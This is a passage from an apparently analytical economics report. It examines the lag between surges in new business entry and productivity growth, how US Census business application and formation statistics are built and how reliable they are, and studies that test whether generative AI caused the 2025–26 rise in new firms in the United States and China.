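All four rows show a dip and then a gain, but only the two dips after a surge in new establishments are significant at the 5% level. Three of the four gains in years 7–8 are significant at the 10% level, including both that follow a surge in new firms. The best estimate for new firms therefore puts the gain about as long after the surge as the earlier study did. The two studies share four authors and many years and industries, so their agreement is weaker support than an independent result would be.

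Outside high-tech manufacturing, the pattern mostly disappears. Labour productivity growth rose slightly in the period after higher entry, where the theory predicts a dip. Total factor productivity growth fell slightly two periods later and did not recover. The earlier study's precise estimates for "other industries" must therefore come largely from services or other sectors.

Individual industries follow the pattern even less consistently. Semiconductor makers had high entry in the early 1990s and very fast growth in total factor productivity in 1997–99, as expected, but their dispersion grew fastest in 2001–03, after the productivity surge. Among computer makers, Cunningham and colleagues saw no obvious link between entry and later dispersion.

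### The productivity J-curve

Failed experiments are one reason for an early dip. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) gives another, which applies to incumbents as well as new firms. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, have uses across the economy. They need intangible investment, such as new processes and training, which national accounts measure poorly.

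Suppose a bureau's ten translators bring in $1.5 million a year, and two of them spend a year designing a new workflow. Sales fall to $1.2 million, so revenue per employee drops from $150,000 to $120,000. If the workflow is worth $300,000, the bureau has produced as much as before, but the statistics omit a fifth of its output. The next year, all ten translate with the new workflow and bring in $1.8 million. The statistics now overstate growth in total factor productivity because they include the extra sales but not the workflow that helped produce them. The omitted output in the first year and the overstated growth in the second produce the J-curve.

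Measured productivity can be understated for decades. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the intangible investment that went with computer hardware and software would raise the level of US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%.

In this model the dip is partly measurement error, but there is evidence that AI can also cause a real dip. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers covering 2017 and 2021, when industrial AI mostly made predictions from data. Factories one standard deviation higher on the paper's index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity. A method designed to isolate AI's causal effect gave a loss of about 44%, though only for factories whose decision to adopt depended on having enough AI expertise. Factories that used more AI also held more unfinished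 goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which are all signs of a costly reorganisation.

The same study found that the early adopters that survived later grew faster, especially the young ones. Much of the loss occurred at older factories, and about half of it was associated with their abandoning management practices that had worked well. This supports the argument that new firms adapt more easily. If they do, the dip should be shallower in an economy where entrants do most of the adopting than in one where incumbents do.

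The J-curve predicts slow productivity growth in the years after a surge of entry, but growth would also be slow if the new firms had nothing useful to offer. Researchers can tell the two cases apart only in later years, when the J-curve predicts faster growth.

### Applying the timing to the 2020s

New business creation in the United States jumped in 2020 and, in Haltiwanger's view, reached "a new plateau" in 2021. The following schedule shifts the periods in Foster and colleagues forward to cover this rise.

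| Entry | Slower productivity growth | Faster productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–22 | 2023–25 | 2026–28 |
| 2023–25 | 2026–28 | 2029–31 |

The two rows overlap in 2026–28, when the gain from the first group of firms coincides with the dip from the second. If entry stayed one point above its old level throughout, productivity growth in those years would be 1.14 − 0.52 = 0.62 points higher in high-tech industries and 0.87 − 0.79 = 0.08 points higher in others, the latter too small to detect. If entry rises and stays high, productivity growth should therefore accelerate much less than it would after a temporary surge.

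Productivity has grown faster in the years when the historical pattern pointed to a dip. In July 2024 Haltiwanger still called the productivity figures "pretty anemic", according to Michigan Public, but the longer record looks better. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts annual growth since mid-2022 at about 2.2%, faster than in the 2010s. He notes that the acceleration began around the time of the pandemic rise in business formation, when investment in AI was still small. The new firms may have raised productivity unusually early, or something unrelated may have outweighed their drag on it. The historical estimates compare industries, so a national total cannot show which explanation is right.

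Early evidence from the 2026–28 window is mixed. Luck reports in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5% over the year to the first quarter of 2026. But the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of total factor productivity, which removes the effect of firms working their existing staff and equipment harder, grew by only 0.07%. Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he thought the economy was moving from experimenting with AI to putting it to practical use, though he cautioned that confirming a lasting trend would take several more periods of growth.

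Even if productivity does accelerate on schedule, generative AI is unlikely to be the original cause, because most of the firms founded in 2020–22 predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Haltiwanger links many of them to remote work, which moved customers from city centres to suburbs and created openings for cafés and restaurants there. Much of that activity only changed location, so there is little reason to expect it to raise national productivity. He expects more from the technology start-ups, including those working on AI. If the historical lag holds, the gain from firms founded in 2023–25 would come in 2029–31.

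### Whether AI would follow the same schedule

The main reason to expect a shorter lag is that shakeouts have come sooner where technology improved faster. *Creative Destruction in Industries* (Jovanovic and Tse, 2006) compared eight of Gort and Klepper's products, measuring technical progress by the fall in a product's price. The price of penicillin fell by 57% a year and its shakeout began after 7 years, while zipper prices fell by 4% a year and the shakeout began after 63 years. The relationship is loose, since electric shaver prices fell by only 5% a year and the shakeout began after 8 years.

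Jovanovic and Tse explain the pattern through the replacement of equipment. A firm that has bought a machine keeps using it until the machine's revenue no longer covers its upkeep, which is a natural time to leave the industry. Better machines lower the product's price, so firms reach that point sooner when progress is faster. With interest at 5% and yearly upkeep at 10% of a machine's purchase price, their equation gives a first shakeout after about 19 years if new machines improve by 5% a year, and after about 8 years if they improve by 20% a year.

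AI models have improved much faster than that, but most firms rent them. A bureau can switch to a better one in an afternoon, without waiting for an old machine to wear out. This removes the delay in the economic model, and also its reason for firms to exit the market at the same time. Firms still need time to reorganise and win customers, which the economic model leaves out.

Competition has also sped up over the long run. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) found that the average time between a product's launch and the entry of later competitors fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967–86. This is the wait before entry, not the lag from entry to productivity growth, so it only indirectly supports a shorter lag. Computers are a closer comparison. Their spread was obvious by 1987, but productivity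 did not surge until the mid-1990s, partly because firms had to buy hardware before they could learn to use it. Most AI users already have the hardware they need.

AI might also break the link between entry and later productivity growth. If incumbents adopt AI quickly, productivity could rise without an earlier surge of entry. Or new firms might experiment and succeed without ever hiring, so that reallocation moves sales but few workers. Foster and colleagues studied only employer businesses, so their method would miss these firms, even though the growing revenue gap among solo founders could be a sign of the same experimentation.

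A shorter lag would leave less time to act on the data. If productivity growth follows a rise in entry by six years, the 21-month delay in publishing the Census Bureau's firm-size tables hardly matters. If AI cut the lag to two years, those tables would arrive just as productivity began to rise, and only the monthly count of business applications would still give much warning.

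## Counting new businesses

Most people who file a business application in the United States never hire anyone. Of the 501,609 applications filed in October 2026, the Census Bureau expects only 27,867 to become employers within four quarters. Applications have grown by 72% since 2018–19, and about five-sixths of that growth comes from applications without the traits that predict a payroll.

### From a tax number to a payroll

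Applicants request an employer identification number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, on Form SS-4. The total in the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) excludes estates, trusts and a few industries where applicants rarely hire, and the other series cover fewer applications.

| Series | What it counts | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Business applications | Most requests for an employer identification number | 501,609 |
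| Likely-employer applications | Applicants that are corporations, plan to hire, give a date for first wages, or belong to industries where new firms often hire, such as restaurants | 144,314 |
| Applications with planned wages | Applicants that give a date for first wages | 34,131 |
| Projected formations | Applications that the Census Bureau expects to lead to a payroll within four quarters | 27,867 |

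According to the Census Bureau, sole proprietors without employees can use their social security number for tax, so a translator who goes freelance may never appear in the count of business applications. If the translator sets up a one-person limited liability company and requests a tax number, that request is counted as one application. An application from a corporation is also counted as a likely-employer application, and one that gives a date for first wages is also counted as an application with planned wages. The business is counted as a formation only when it first owes payroll tax.

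Total applications are the only one of these series that covers many solo businesses, so they best measure how many people want to start a business. Planned wages are the most direct evidence that an applicant intends to hire. In *Surging Business Formation in the Pandemic*, Decker and Haltiwanger (2023) consider projected formations a more reliable predictor of the number of new employers than likely-employer applications, especially within a single sector, because the projection uses more of the applicant's traits.

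The application counts change little after publication. The Census Bureau revised its July 2026 count from 578,926 to 575,501, for example. Once a year it also recalculates its seasonal adjustments and corrects industry codes for the previous five years. Definitions can change too. In 2023 Decker and Haltiwanger found likely-employer applications about 30% above their 2019 level. In the current series, which uses a different list of qualifying industries, the figure for the same months is 39%. Figures from different years' releases are therefore hard to compare.

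Formation counts take far longer to become final. In mid-2026, the Census Bureau could count actual formations only for applications filed through December 2022. At that pace, it will not know how many of September 2026's applicants hired someone until about the end of 2029. Nearly every formation figure since the release of ChatGPT is therefore a projection from a statistical model that estimates each application's chance of leading to a payroll. If AI now lets founders manage without staff where similar founders used to hire, the projections will be too high, and nobody will know by how much until the payroll records arrive.

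### The record to October 2026

*Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (Duprey, 2026) reports that monthly applications rose from 385,555 in January 2025 to 513,819 that September. They peaked in July 2026, then fell to 534,947 in September and 501,609 in October, the seventh month in a row above 500,000.

News reports described the first half of 2026 as a record, with about 3.23 million business applications, 12% more than a year earlier, but said likely-employer applications grew only 1.7%. The Census Bureau's seasonally adjusted series show faster growth, about 17% for all applications (*Business Applications*) and 6.7% for likely employers (*High-Propensity Business Applications*).

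The calendar probably explains most of the difference. In the Census Bureau's *Business Applications with Planned Wages*, the unadjusted count is 36% above the adjusted one for January 2025 but only 9% above it for January 2026. We would expect this if January 2025 had five reporting weeks and January 2026 had four. The first half of 2026 would then have had 25 weeks, compared with 26 a year earlier. Multiplying the 2026 count by 25/26 reduces growth of 17% to 12.5% and growth of 6.7% to 2.6%, close to the reported figures.

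The gap between the two series exists on either basis. The first half of 2025 began with an unusually low January, and likely-employer growth looks weaker when measured against earlier years. Likely-employer applications in the first half of 2026 were 3% higher than in the same period of 2024 but 2% lower than in that of 2023, so only total applications set a record.

The Census Bureau's adjusted count of business applications with planned wages was 15% lower in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, and 9% lower than in the first half of 2019. Much of the drop came between July 2025, when there were 44,071 applications, and September, when there were 36,934. October's count of 34,131 was the lowest since the series began in July 2004, apart from March and April 2020. Founders may have become less willing to hire, but such an abrupt change could also mean that applicants,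 or the software they use, began completing the form differently.

### The yield

The yield is the share of applications that become employer businesses within four quarters. For September 2026 it is 29,022 ÷ 534,947, or 5.4%. The earlier yields in the table below use observed formations from the Census Bureau's *Spliced Business Formations Within Four Quarters*. Their application counts come from O'Trakoun's industry averages for 2010–19, Duprey for 2018–19 and the Census Bureau's *Business Applications* for 2021.

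| Period | Applications per month | Formations per month | Yield | Formations are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–19 | 241,117 | 23,842 | 9.9% | observed |
| 2018–19 | 292,344 | 24,230 | 8.3% | observed |
| 2021 | 450,804 | 26,390 | 5.9% | observed |
| July 2026 | 578,926 | 29,959 | 5.2% | projected |
| September 2026 | 534,947 | 29,022 | 5.4% | projected |
| October 2026 | 501,609 | 27,867 | 5.6% | projected |

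The yield for 2019 alone was about 8.0%, if applications that year were close to the two-year average. In 2005 there were 35,865 formations a month, a yield of about 15% if that year had as many applications as an average year of the 2010s. The number of formations per 100 likely-employer applications, which requires no such assumption, also fell, from 29 in 2005 to 21 in 2019 and, if the projection is right, 19 in October 2026.

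Most of the fall therefore came before generative AI, as did most of the rise in applications. By 2021, applications had already risen three-quarters of the way from their 2018–19 average to their October 2026 level. Generative AI could have kept applications high when they would otherwise have fallen back, but the count alone cannot show whether it did.

Between 2018–19 and October 2026, monthly applications rose by 209,265 and formations by 3,637. If the kinds of founders who applied before the pandemic still hire at the old rate, only 1.7% of the additional applications lead to a payroll within a year. Projected formations are still 22% below their 2005 level.

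The projections may be too high. The Census Bureau's *Projected Business Formations Within Four Quarters* includes estimates for years whose outcome is now known. These estimates are 23% too low for 2005, 8% too low for 2019 and 5% too high for 2021. As a result, they show formations growing by 29% between 2019 and 2021, but actual growth was 13%. If the error has continued to move in the same direction, the true yield for 2026 is below 5.4%.

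The fall in applications with planned wages is another reason to doubt the projection. In 2019 there were 59 formations for every 100 such applications, but the October 2026 projection implies 82. Either more employers now come from applicants who leave the wage date blank, or the projection is too high.

### Applications and actual births during the pandemic

The pandemic surge is the best available test of whether a jump in applications leads to new firms. Applications fell in March and April 2020, reached a record in July, declined, and rose again in early 2021. At the time it was unclear whether these applicants would open for business. Decker and Haltiwanger found that before the pandemic, applications from likely employers had a correlation of 0.9 with the number of new employer firms, and a 1% rise in one went with a rise of about 1% in the other.

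New employers followed the increase in applications after a delay. Establishment births rose substantially from the second quarter of 2021, and firm births jumped in the year to March 2022. The industries and places with the largest increases in applications also had large increases in new employers, which would be unlikely if most of the applications had been empty. *What does the pandemic surge in (U.S.) startups mean?* (Decker 2025) reports that new establishments created about a million jobs a quarter from mid-2021 to the third quarter of 2024, compared with 850,000 in 2019.

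But the number of new employers rose much less than applications. Current figures show 40% more likely-employer applications in 2021 than in 2019, but only 13% more applicants who became employers within four quarters of applying. Some applicants take up to eight quarters to hire, so the four-quarter count misses part of the response. Even so, the old one-for-one relationship between applications and new employers would have poorly predicted the size of the increase.

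AI had little to do with this surge. Online and other non-store retailers accounted for more than 20% of the rise in total applications between 2019 and 2022, and five narrowly defined industries accounted for more than half. These included professional and technical services, and trucking, where applications peaked during the supply-chain problems of 2021. Decker and Haltiwanger mention AI as one possible influence on professional services, but applications there began rising in 2020. Remote work was another important cause of the surge.

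Applications were least informative in retail. Decker found that the Census Bureau's projections matched actual firm births well in most sectors but were too high in retail. He suggests that many retail applications come from people without a serious plan ("cheap talk") or from online merchants who never hire. This matters for the latest figures because retail accounted for about 17% of the increase in applications between the 2010s and February 2026, more than any other sector.

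O'Trakoun compares applications with establishment births and concludes that the growth in applications since early 2025 is likely to produce new businesses, because the two series have historically moved together. He adds that applications have risen most in industries with strong past job growth. His births data stop too early to test the prediction, and his chart uses total applications, whose recent growth comes mainly from people who are unlikely to hire.

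Later data do not yet show a surge in hiring by new businesses. New establishments had 949,000 jobs in the first quarter of 2026, fewer than the quarterly average of about a million in 2021–24, although business applications had been rising for most of the previous year. Decker had noted a "seeming divergence" between applications and employer entry in June 2025. Many applicants from 2025 still have time to hire, so business births through 2027 will be a better test.

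### Other reasons applications rise

Side businesses are one likely source of the recent growth. Duprey considers AI the main cause of the boom, but he also argues that workers who feel insecure are building a backup income. The University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment stood at 48.0 in October 2026, down from 53.6 a year earlier, while unemployment was only 4.1%. Researchers could test whether side businesses are driving the growth by matching applicants with wage records to see how many keep their old jobs. In published data, a rise in side businesses would show up as more nonemployers with lower average receipts. Nonemployer data for 2026 is scheduled for release in autumn 2028. AI and insecurity can also act together, since a worried employee is more likely to try a side business if AI makes it cheap to start.

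Other founders may start businesses because they cannot find jobs, but evidence from the pandemic did not support this explanation. Decker compared states and found that growth in applications per person was higher where more workers quit but was unrelated to layoffs. People who quit were probably leaving to start or join new firms. The same comparison for 2025–26 would also need to include hiring rates, because someone who finishes college and finds no work has neither quit nor been laid off.

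In the meantime, the mix of applications offers a hint about why people are starting businesses. In the 2007–09 recession, applications from likely employers fell while the others stayed roughly flat, as people without jobs turned to self-employment. In 2020 and 2021, every series rose. In 2026, applications with planned wages fell while total applications rose. That looks more like a period in which people work for themselves because firms aren't hiring, but it would also fit founders using AI instead of hiring their first employees.

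Some applications are for holding companies, which own other businesses, or shells, which have no activity of their own. In O'Trakoun's data, applications classed as management of companies rose from an average of 1,593 a month in the 2010s to 6,679 in February 2026. That is the fastest growth of any named industry, but it makes up only 2% of the total increase. Shells may also register under another industry, such as real estate. They could be identified from their tax returns, which would show no sales or staff. The IRS could also count how many employer identification numbers each person requests, because it has required applicants to name a responsible individual since May 2019. The Census Bureau does not receive that part of the form.

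Easier filing could raise the count without any change in people's plans. The federal tax number is already free and available online, according to the IRS, so if filing has recently become easier, the change must come from elsewhere, such as state registration or software that completes the forms. If a state cuts its fee or opens a better website, applications should jump there soon afterwards but not in neighbouring states. Anyone can check for such a jump in the monthly state counts that the Census Bureau publishes.

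The count depends on the IRS's online system, which the agency took offline from 30 December 2025 to 5 January 2026, as the Census Bureau warned users. Applications fell from 537,266 in November to 496,139 in December, then rose to 526,882 in January. Some of the applications in the record first half of 2026 had probably been delayed from December by the shutdown.

Government programmes and tax rules can also encourage people to request a tax number they don't otherwise need. In 2020, some suspected that sole proprietors were requesting numbers to get loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, a federal scheme for businesses hit by the pandemic. Decker and Haltiwanger cite a study that matched loan records to tax number applications and found only 800 borrowers who had requested a number after applying for a loan. The average borrower had requested one about seven years earlier. Matching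 records is the most direct way to test whether a programme has this effect. When researchers can't access the records, the next best evidence is a sudden change in applications on the date a rule takes effect.

Government spending and easy credit can encourage entry more broadly. Decker measured how strongly each industry's entry had responded to fiscal stimulus, house prices and long-term interest rates before the pandemic. Industries that had been more sensitive to each of these had larger surges in 2021–22. The relationships weakened when he included all three together, and he describes the policy work as preliminary. The same measures could help test whether credit or stimulus caused the 2025–26 rise. If so, entry should again have risen most in the industries that have historically responded to them.

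### Registries outside the federal tax system

State company registrations have also surged. Marginal Revolution's *New Business Formation is Surging–Again* cites a count by Registered Agents Inc. of 2.9 million new corporations and other companies across all 50 states in the first five months of 2026, a record for that period. This makes it unlikely that the rise in federal applications comes from a quirk of the tax form. But a state registration, like a tax number, records only the creation of a legal entity, not whether the business will operate or hire.

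Business registers in other countries help separate causes specific to the United States from shared ones. Decker found that business registrations or firm births also surged after 2020 in Australia and France, but not in most of the other countries he compared, although the pandemic affected all of them. AI tools are also available in many countries, so if they were the main cause of the recent rise, a similar rise should appear even in countries that had no surge after 2020.

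Marginal Revolution reports that business registrations in France have also reached record levels, mainly because of micro-entrepreneurs, people registered under a simplified scheme for small-scale self-employment. So France, like the United States, has many new businesses but few new employers. French registrations were already rising before generative AI, however, so the French increase alone is not enough to tell whether AI is responsible.

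## Testing whether AI caused the rise in new businesses

To estimate how much of the rise in business applications AI caused, economists have compared parts of the economy with different exposure to AI. If AI makes it easier to start a firm, entry should have risen most where AI is most useful, starting after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Several studies find this pattern, but their estimates of the effect's size differ, and in the American data the effects of AI are very hard to separate from those of remote work.

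### How the comparison works

Economists call the method difference-in-differences. Suppose founders start 200 translation bureaus and 500 roofing firms in the year before ChatGPT, and 260 bureaus and 600 roofing firms in a later year. Translation has grown by 30% and roofing by 20%. Roofers make little use of AI, so their 20% stands for everything else that changed, such as consumer demand. Since 1.30/1.20 is about 1.08, the method credits AI with an 8% rise in new bureaus. With many industries and dates, researchers estimate

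log(entry) = industry effect + date effect + β × (exposed × after) + error

where "exposed × after" is 1 for an exposed industry after late 2022 and 0 otherwise. β is the extra growth in exposed industries.

β measures the effect of AI only if translation and roofing would have grown at the same rate without it. Researchers can check whether the two industries grew at the same rate before late 2022, but not whether they would have continued to. There must also be no other change that began to favour exposed industries at about the same time. Finally, exposure must not depend on entry, as it would if a boom in new software firms made the software industry use AI more heavily.

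Finally, AI must not affect entry in the comparison group. If a roofer starts a business alone because ChatGPT can write the quotes, AI has raised entry in roofing too, and β is too low. If AI leads a roofer to open a translation bureau instead of a roofing business, entry falls in roofing as it rises in translation, and β is too high.

### Measuring exposure

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, measured each industry's exposure to AI by what people use AI for. They took the share of conversations with Anthropic's Claude in December 2024 that concerned each of about 19,000 work tasks, combined the tasks into occupation scores, and averaged those scores within each industry, weighted by employment. Software publishers score 0.121 and coal mines 0.0008. They then split industries at the median, about 0.004, which is close to the score for car dealers. The "exposed" half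 therefore includes many industries only slightly more exposed than car dealers. It also includes taxi services, which rank seventh overall, presumably because some of these companies employ programmers.

*Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) used an older index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, which scores industries by what AI could do in their occupations. The scores run from −2.00 for agriculture to 2.04 for finance.

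Whether a study measures exposure to AI by use or by capability can change the result. Yan and Zhou (2026), in *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship*, followed the careers of a 2% sample of American LinkedIn users to early 2025. When they measured exposure by AI use, they found that researchers and engineers from exposed industries were about 0.18 percentage points more likely to hold a founder's title by the end of the period. The increase was only 0.05 to 0.08 points, and not statistically significant, when they measured exposure by what GPT-4 could do.

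Yan and Zhou conclude that people respond to tools they actually use. But both usage measures date from at least two years after ChatGPT's release, so they may partly reflect the rise in new businesses they are meant to explain. Bena and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that their ranking of industries correlates at 0.7 to 0.8 with two rankings based on AI capabilities. They also get similar estimates from conversations with Microsoft's Copilot.

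### New firms in exposed American industries

Bena and colleagues first applied their measure to the Census Bureau's monthly data for about 20 broad sectors, from January 2020 to April 2025. After August 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, business applications grew 3.8% more in exposed sectors than in the others. Likely-employer applications also grew 3.8% more, and projected business formations within four quarters grew 5.6% more.

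They then counted new firms in 286 detailed industries, using a commercial directory of American businesses called Data Axle. In 2023–24, exposed industries had over 20% more new firms than the comparison predicted from 2020–22. The two results differ so much for several reasons:

- **Industry detail.** A broad sector mixes exposed and unexposed industries, which dilutes the difference between sectors.
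- **Small industries.** Each detailed industry counts equally, and half of the yearly counts are seven firms or fewer. The researchers took the logarithm of one plus the count, so going from no new firms to one has the same effect on the estimate as going from 99 to 199.
- **What is counted.** The directory lists only firms it has found, about 18,000 new ones a year, whereas more than 300,000 of the applications filed in 2021 led to a payroll. If the directory became better at finding new firms in exposed industries, entry would seem to rise there.
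- **Chance.** The 95% confidence interval for the larger estimate runs from about 4% to 47%, so the true effect could be close to the smaller one.

In a separate sample of 42,537 start-ups from Crunchbase, a database of innovative companies, those in exposed fields had about 25% fewer employees at the end of their founding year than the comparison predicted. Yet in Census data, jobs at firms less than two years old grew 7.4% more in exposed industries. Bena and colleagues conclude that the increase in the number of new firms more than offset their smaller size.

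The arithmetic doesn't support that explanation. With 24% more firms, each 24% smaller, employment would fall by about 6% (1.24 × 0.76 = 0.94). The three figures come from different sets of firms, so they need not be consistent with each other. The estimated gain in jobs is also the least certain of the three, since it is significant only at the 10% level and has a 95% confidence interval from −1% to 17%.

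To find out how AI might encourage entry, the researchers used language models to search for evidence about 44,000 of the start-ups. They distinguished AI-native firms from AI-enabled ones, which use generative AI in their own operations, though a firm can be both. Among start-ups founded since 2023 with enough evidence to classify, 43% were AI-native. The researchers verified internal use at far fewer firms, about 1,250, but few companies disclose which software they use.

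Both shares rose after 2022, and rose most in exposed fields. This is some evidence that firms relying on AI drove the extra entry, but it is not the proof that Bena and colleagues take it to be. A founder who would have started an ordinary software company in 2021 might start an AI company in 2024, which would raise the AI-native share without adding any firms.

Other American research also finds more market entry. Marchesi and Tang's *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?* reports more new firms in industries exposed to AI up to the third quarter of 2023, with no change in closures. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) links a rise in new firms to venture capitalists making smaller and more frequent investments.

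*When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation that shares its title with a newer paper by Marchesi and Tang, puts the increase at over 10%. Its exposure measure suits the question better than the others because it scores how much AI can help with the work of starting a firm. Language models produced the scores from business guides and case studies, and a survey of 582 new entrepreneurs was used to check them. Entry rose mainly in industries where founders need to experiment and AI can help them do it. New firms in those industries were also more likely to survive and grew faster, which would be surprising if most founders were just following a trend.

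### Nineteen sectors and 83 industries

Gallacher compared the growth of business applications in 19 sectors between October 2022 and March 2026. Each additional unit of AI exposure, roughly the difference between real estate and education, was associated with 15 percentage points more growth. Applications grew by 46% in professional services, which has an exposure score of 1.71, and by 7% in construction, which has a score of −1.10.

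With so few sectors, a single one can change the result substantially. Applications in finance, the most exposed sector, grew by only 7%. Applications in management of companies, which covers holding companies, grew by 95% from a small base of 3,200 a month. Recalculating from Gallacher's published figures without that sector lowers the slope from 15 points to about 10, which is still significant.

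A small effect appeared in early 2023 and faded within about a year. It returned in spring 2024, was significant in every month from May 2024 on, and was still growing when the data ended. Gallacher suggests that founders first experimented with chatbots and later gained more from systems that could carry out several steps on their own.

The average effect over the whole period since ChatGPT's release is about 5% per unit of exposure, with a standard error just as large, so it is not statistically significant. Bena and colleagues found a significant effect of similar size in the same Census series, partly because the two studies calculate uncertainty differently. Gallacher uses the standard correction for the fact that months from the same sector are not independent observations. Bena and colleagues judged that they had too few sectors for that correction and repeatedly resampled the data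 instead. Neither method is very dependable with about 20 sectors.

When Gallacher divided the economy into 83 industries, the slope fell to 3.9 points and was not significant, although using more industries should help. Giving more weight to industries with more applications raised the slope to 11.3 points and made it significant.

Weighting is reasonable, since a jump from 20 applications to 40 in a tiny industry is weak evidence about the economy as a whole. However, it makes the result depend on a few large industries. Even among the 83 industries, law, accounting, consulting and translation are grouped together as professional services, which has about an eighth of all applications. The finer data therefore add no detail about professional services, where AI exposure is high and growth was strong.

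### Remote work as a rival explanation

Jobs that people can do from home mostly involve working on a computer, which is also where AI is most useful. Across the 19 sectors, AI exposure has a correlation of 0.91 with the share of jobs that people can do remotely. Remote work encouraged many people to start businesses after 2020, so exposed industries might have grown without AI.

Gallacher tested this by putting both measures into the same equation. The table shows the difference in application growth, in percentage points, associated with one more unit of AI exposure or ten more remote-capable jobs per hundred. Standard errors are in parentheses.

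| Data | Measures in the equation | AI exposure | Remote work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 sectors | AI only | 15.0 (4.4) | |
| 19 sectors | Remote work only | | 6.4 (2.0) |
| 19 sectors | Both | 11.1 (11.2) | 1.9 (5.0) |
| 82 industries, weighted | AI only | 15.8 (3.1) | |
| 82 industries, weighted | Remote work only | | 7.6 (1.1) |
| 82 industries, weighted | Both | −7.4 (6.7) | 10.3 (2.7) |

With 19 sectors, the measures of remote work and AI exposure are so similar that neither is significant once both are included. With 82 industries, remote work remains significant but AI exposure does not, and the estimate for AI turns negative. The 82 industries leave out one that lacks data on remote work, and the weights differ slightly from those behind the 11.3 figure.

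Gallacher replies that the ability to work remotely is almost a by-product of AI exposure, so controlling for it removes part of the effect under study. This is a fair warning about the method, but it doesn't explain why remote work predicts growth better than AI exposure does.

Timing is a better argument for AI. Remote work spread suddenly in 2020, but exposed and unexposed sectors followed similar trends in the two years before ChatGPT. The gap between them has widened since May 2024, which suggests a more recent cause. The more detailed data support this argument less well, because exposed industries already had unusually high entry during the pandemic.

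Other causes could have widened the gap recently. Applications in transportation fell by 10% between October 2022 and March 2026 as the pandemic boom in trucking ended. Construction depends heavily on interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and 2023. Both sectors have low AI exposure, so any slump in them makes exposed sectors look stronger by comparison.

To check whether exposed industries were simply recovering from the pandemic, Bena and colleagues allowed industries with many closures in 2020–21 to follow a separate trend. This did not change their estimates, and starting the data in 2021 instead of 2020 made the estimates larger. A simple rebound is therefore unlikely, but they did not control for remote work, which can benefit even industries that had few closures.

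### Whether founders lost their jobs

AI could also lead to more new businesses by destroying jobs. For example, translators who lose their work to software might start their own businesses. The comparison would correctly attribute these new firms to AI, but they would not be evidence that AI had made starting a firm more attractive.

Bena and colleagues used founders' LinkedIn profiles to study why they started businesses. After 2022, founders in fields exposed to AI became about 4 percentage points more likely to come from the fastest-growing tenth of employers, compared with an average of 10%. They did not become significantly more likely to come from the fastest-shrinking tenth. Their previous pay did not change relative to other founders' pay, and they were no more likely to take a pay cut. The researchers conclude that opportunity attracted these founders.

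The evidence favours that view without ruling out the other. The estimate for shrinking employers is also positive, at about 3 points with a standard error of 2, which is too imprecise to establish that it is smaller than the estimate for growing ones. A growing company may also dismiss its translators while hiring engineers. The profiles cover founders of about a third of the start-ups in the Crunchbase sample and provide little evidence about the freelancers and side businesses behind many applications.

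Yan and Zhou's results are also consistent with the opportunity explanation, but only for a narrow group. Among people who had worked as researchers or engineers, AI exposure raised the chance of being a founder by an average of 0.12 percentage points, from a base of about 3.5%. The effect was close to zero for everyone else. If AI mainly replaced expertise that founders lacked, the effect should have been at least as large for people without technical experience.

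### Evidence from China

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) compare neighbourhoods instead of industries in *AI as Cofounder*, a presentation of the Chinese study *AI as "Co-founder"*. They divided China into 166,156 cells of about 5 square kilometres and counted the 6% with at least one AI patent from 2010–19 as exposed, reasoning that places with AI skills adopt new tools sooner. They compare cells only within the same city and quarter, so a subsidy or slump that affects a whole city equally cannot produce the result.

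After ChatGPT's release, exposed cells gained about five more new firms per quarter than other cells. The number of small firms (registered capital below one million yuan) rose by 7.7 more than in other cells, while the number of larger firms fell by 3.1 more. Multiplying the overall gain by 10,183 exposed cells and eight quarters gives about 410,000 firms, or 6.0% of all firms registered in China in that period.

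ChatGPT was not officially available in mainland China, although some people reached it by other routes and Chinese companies soon released their own models.

More seriously, the study compares changes in the number of firms rather than percentage changes. Suppose a busy district has 40 new small firms a quarter, a quiet one has two, and small-firm entry rises by 20% everywhere. The busy district gains 8 firms and the quiet one 0.4, so the method gives an effect of 7.6 firms even if AI caused none of the increase. Across China, the average number of new small firms per cell roughly doubled after late 2022, while the number of new larger firms roughly halved. Busy districts would therefore show the reported pattern whatever caused the national change. China also lifted most of its Covid restrictions in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared.

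Cai and colleagues tested whether any innovative or entrepreneurial district would show the same rise. Cells with more non-AI patents than their AI patents would predict had no significant increase. Cells with more new firms before 2019 than their AI patents would predict had a similar pattern, in which small firms increased and larger ones decreased, but the changes were about 85% smaller. However, both tests first remove whatever varies with AI patents, which probably includes much of what makes a district busy. Comparing percentage growth would be a more direct test.

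The estimate is also sensitive to extreme values. When the researchers capped them across the whole sample, the overall effect fell from 5.0 firms to 2.5, which would reduce the national share from 6% to about 3%.

Retail accounts for about a third of the Chinese effect, while software and IT services show almost none, contrary to what the American measures would suggest. Cai and colleagues explain that AI most helps businesses that apply it, such as shops that automate marketing and customer service. They also find that first-time founders gained most, whereas Yan and Zhou find gains mainly among experienced engineers. So the studies may be measuring different effects, even though both countries show more entry where exposure is higher.

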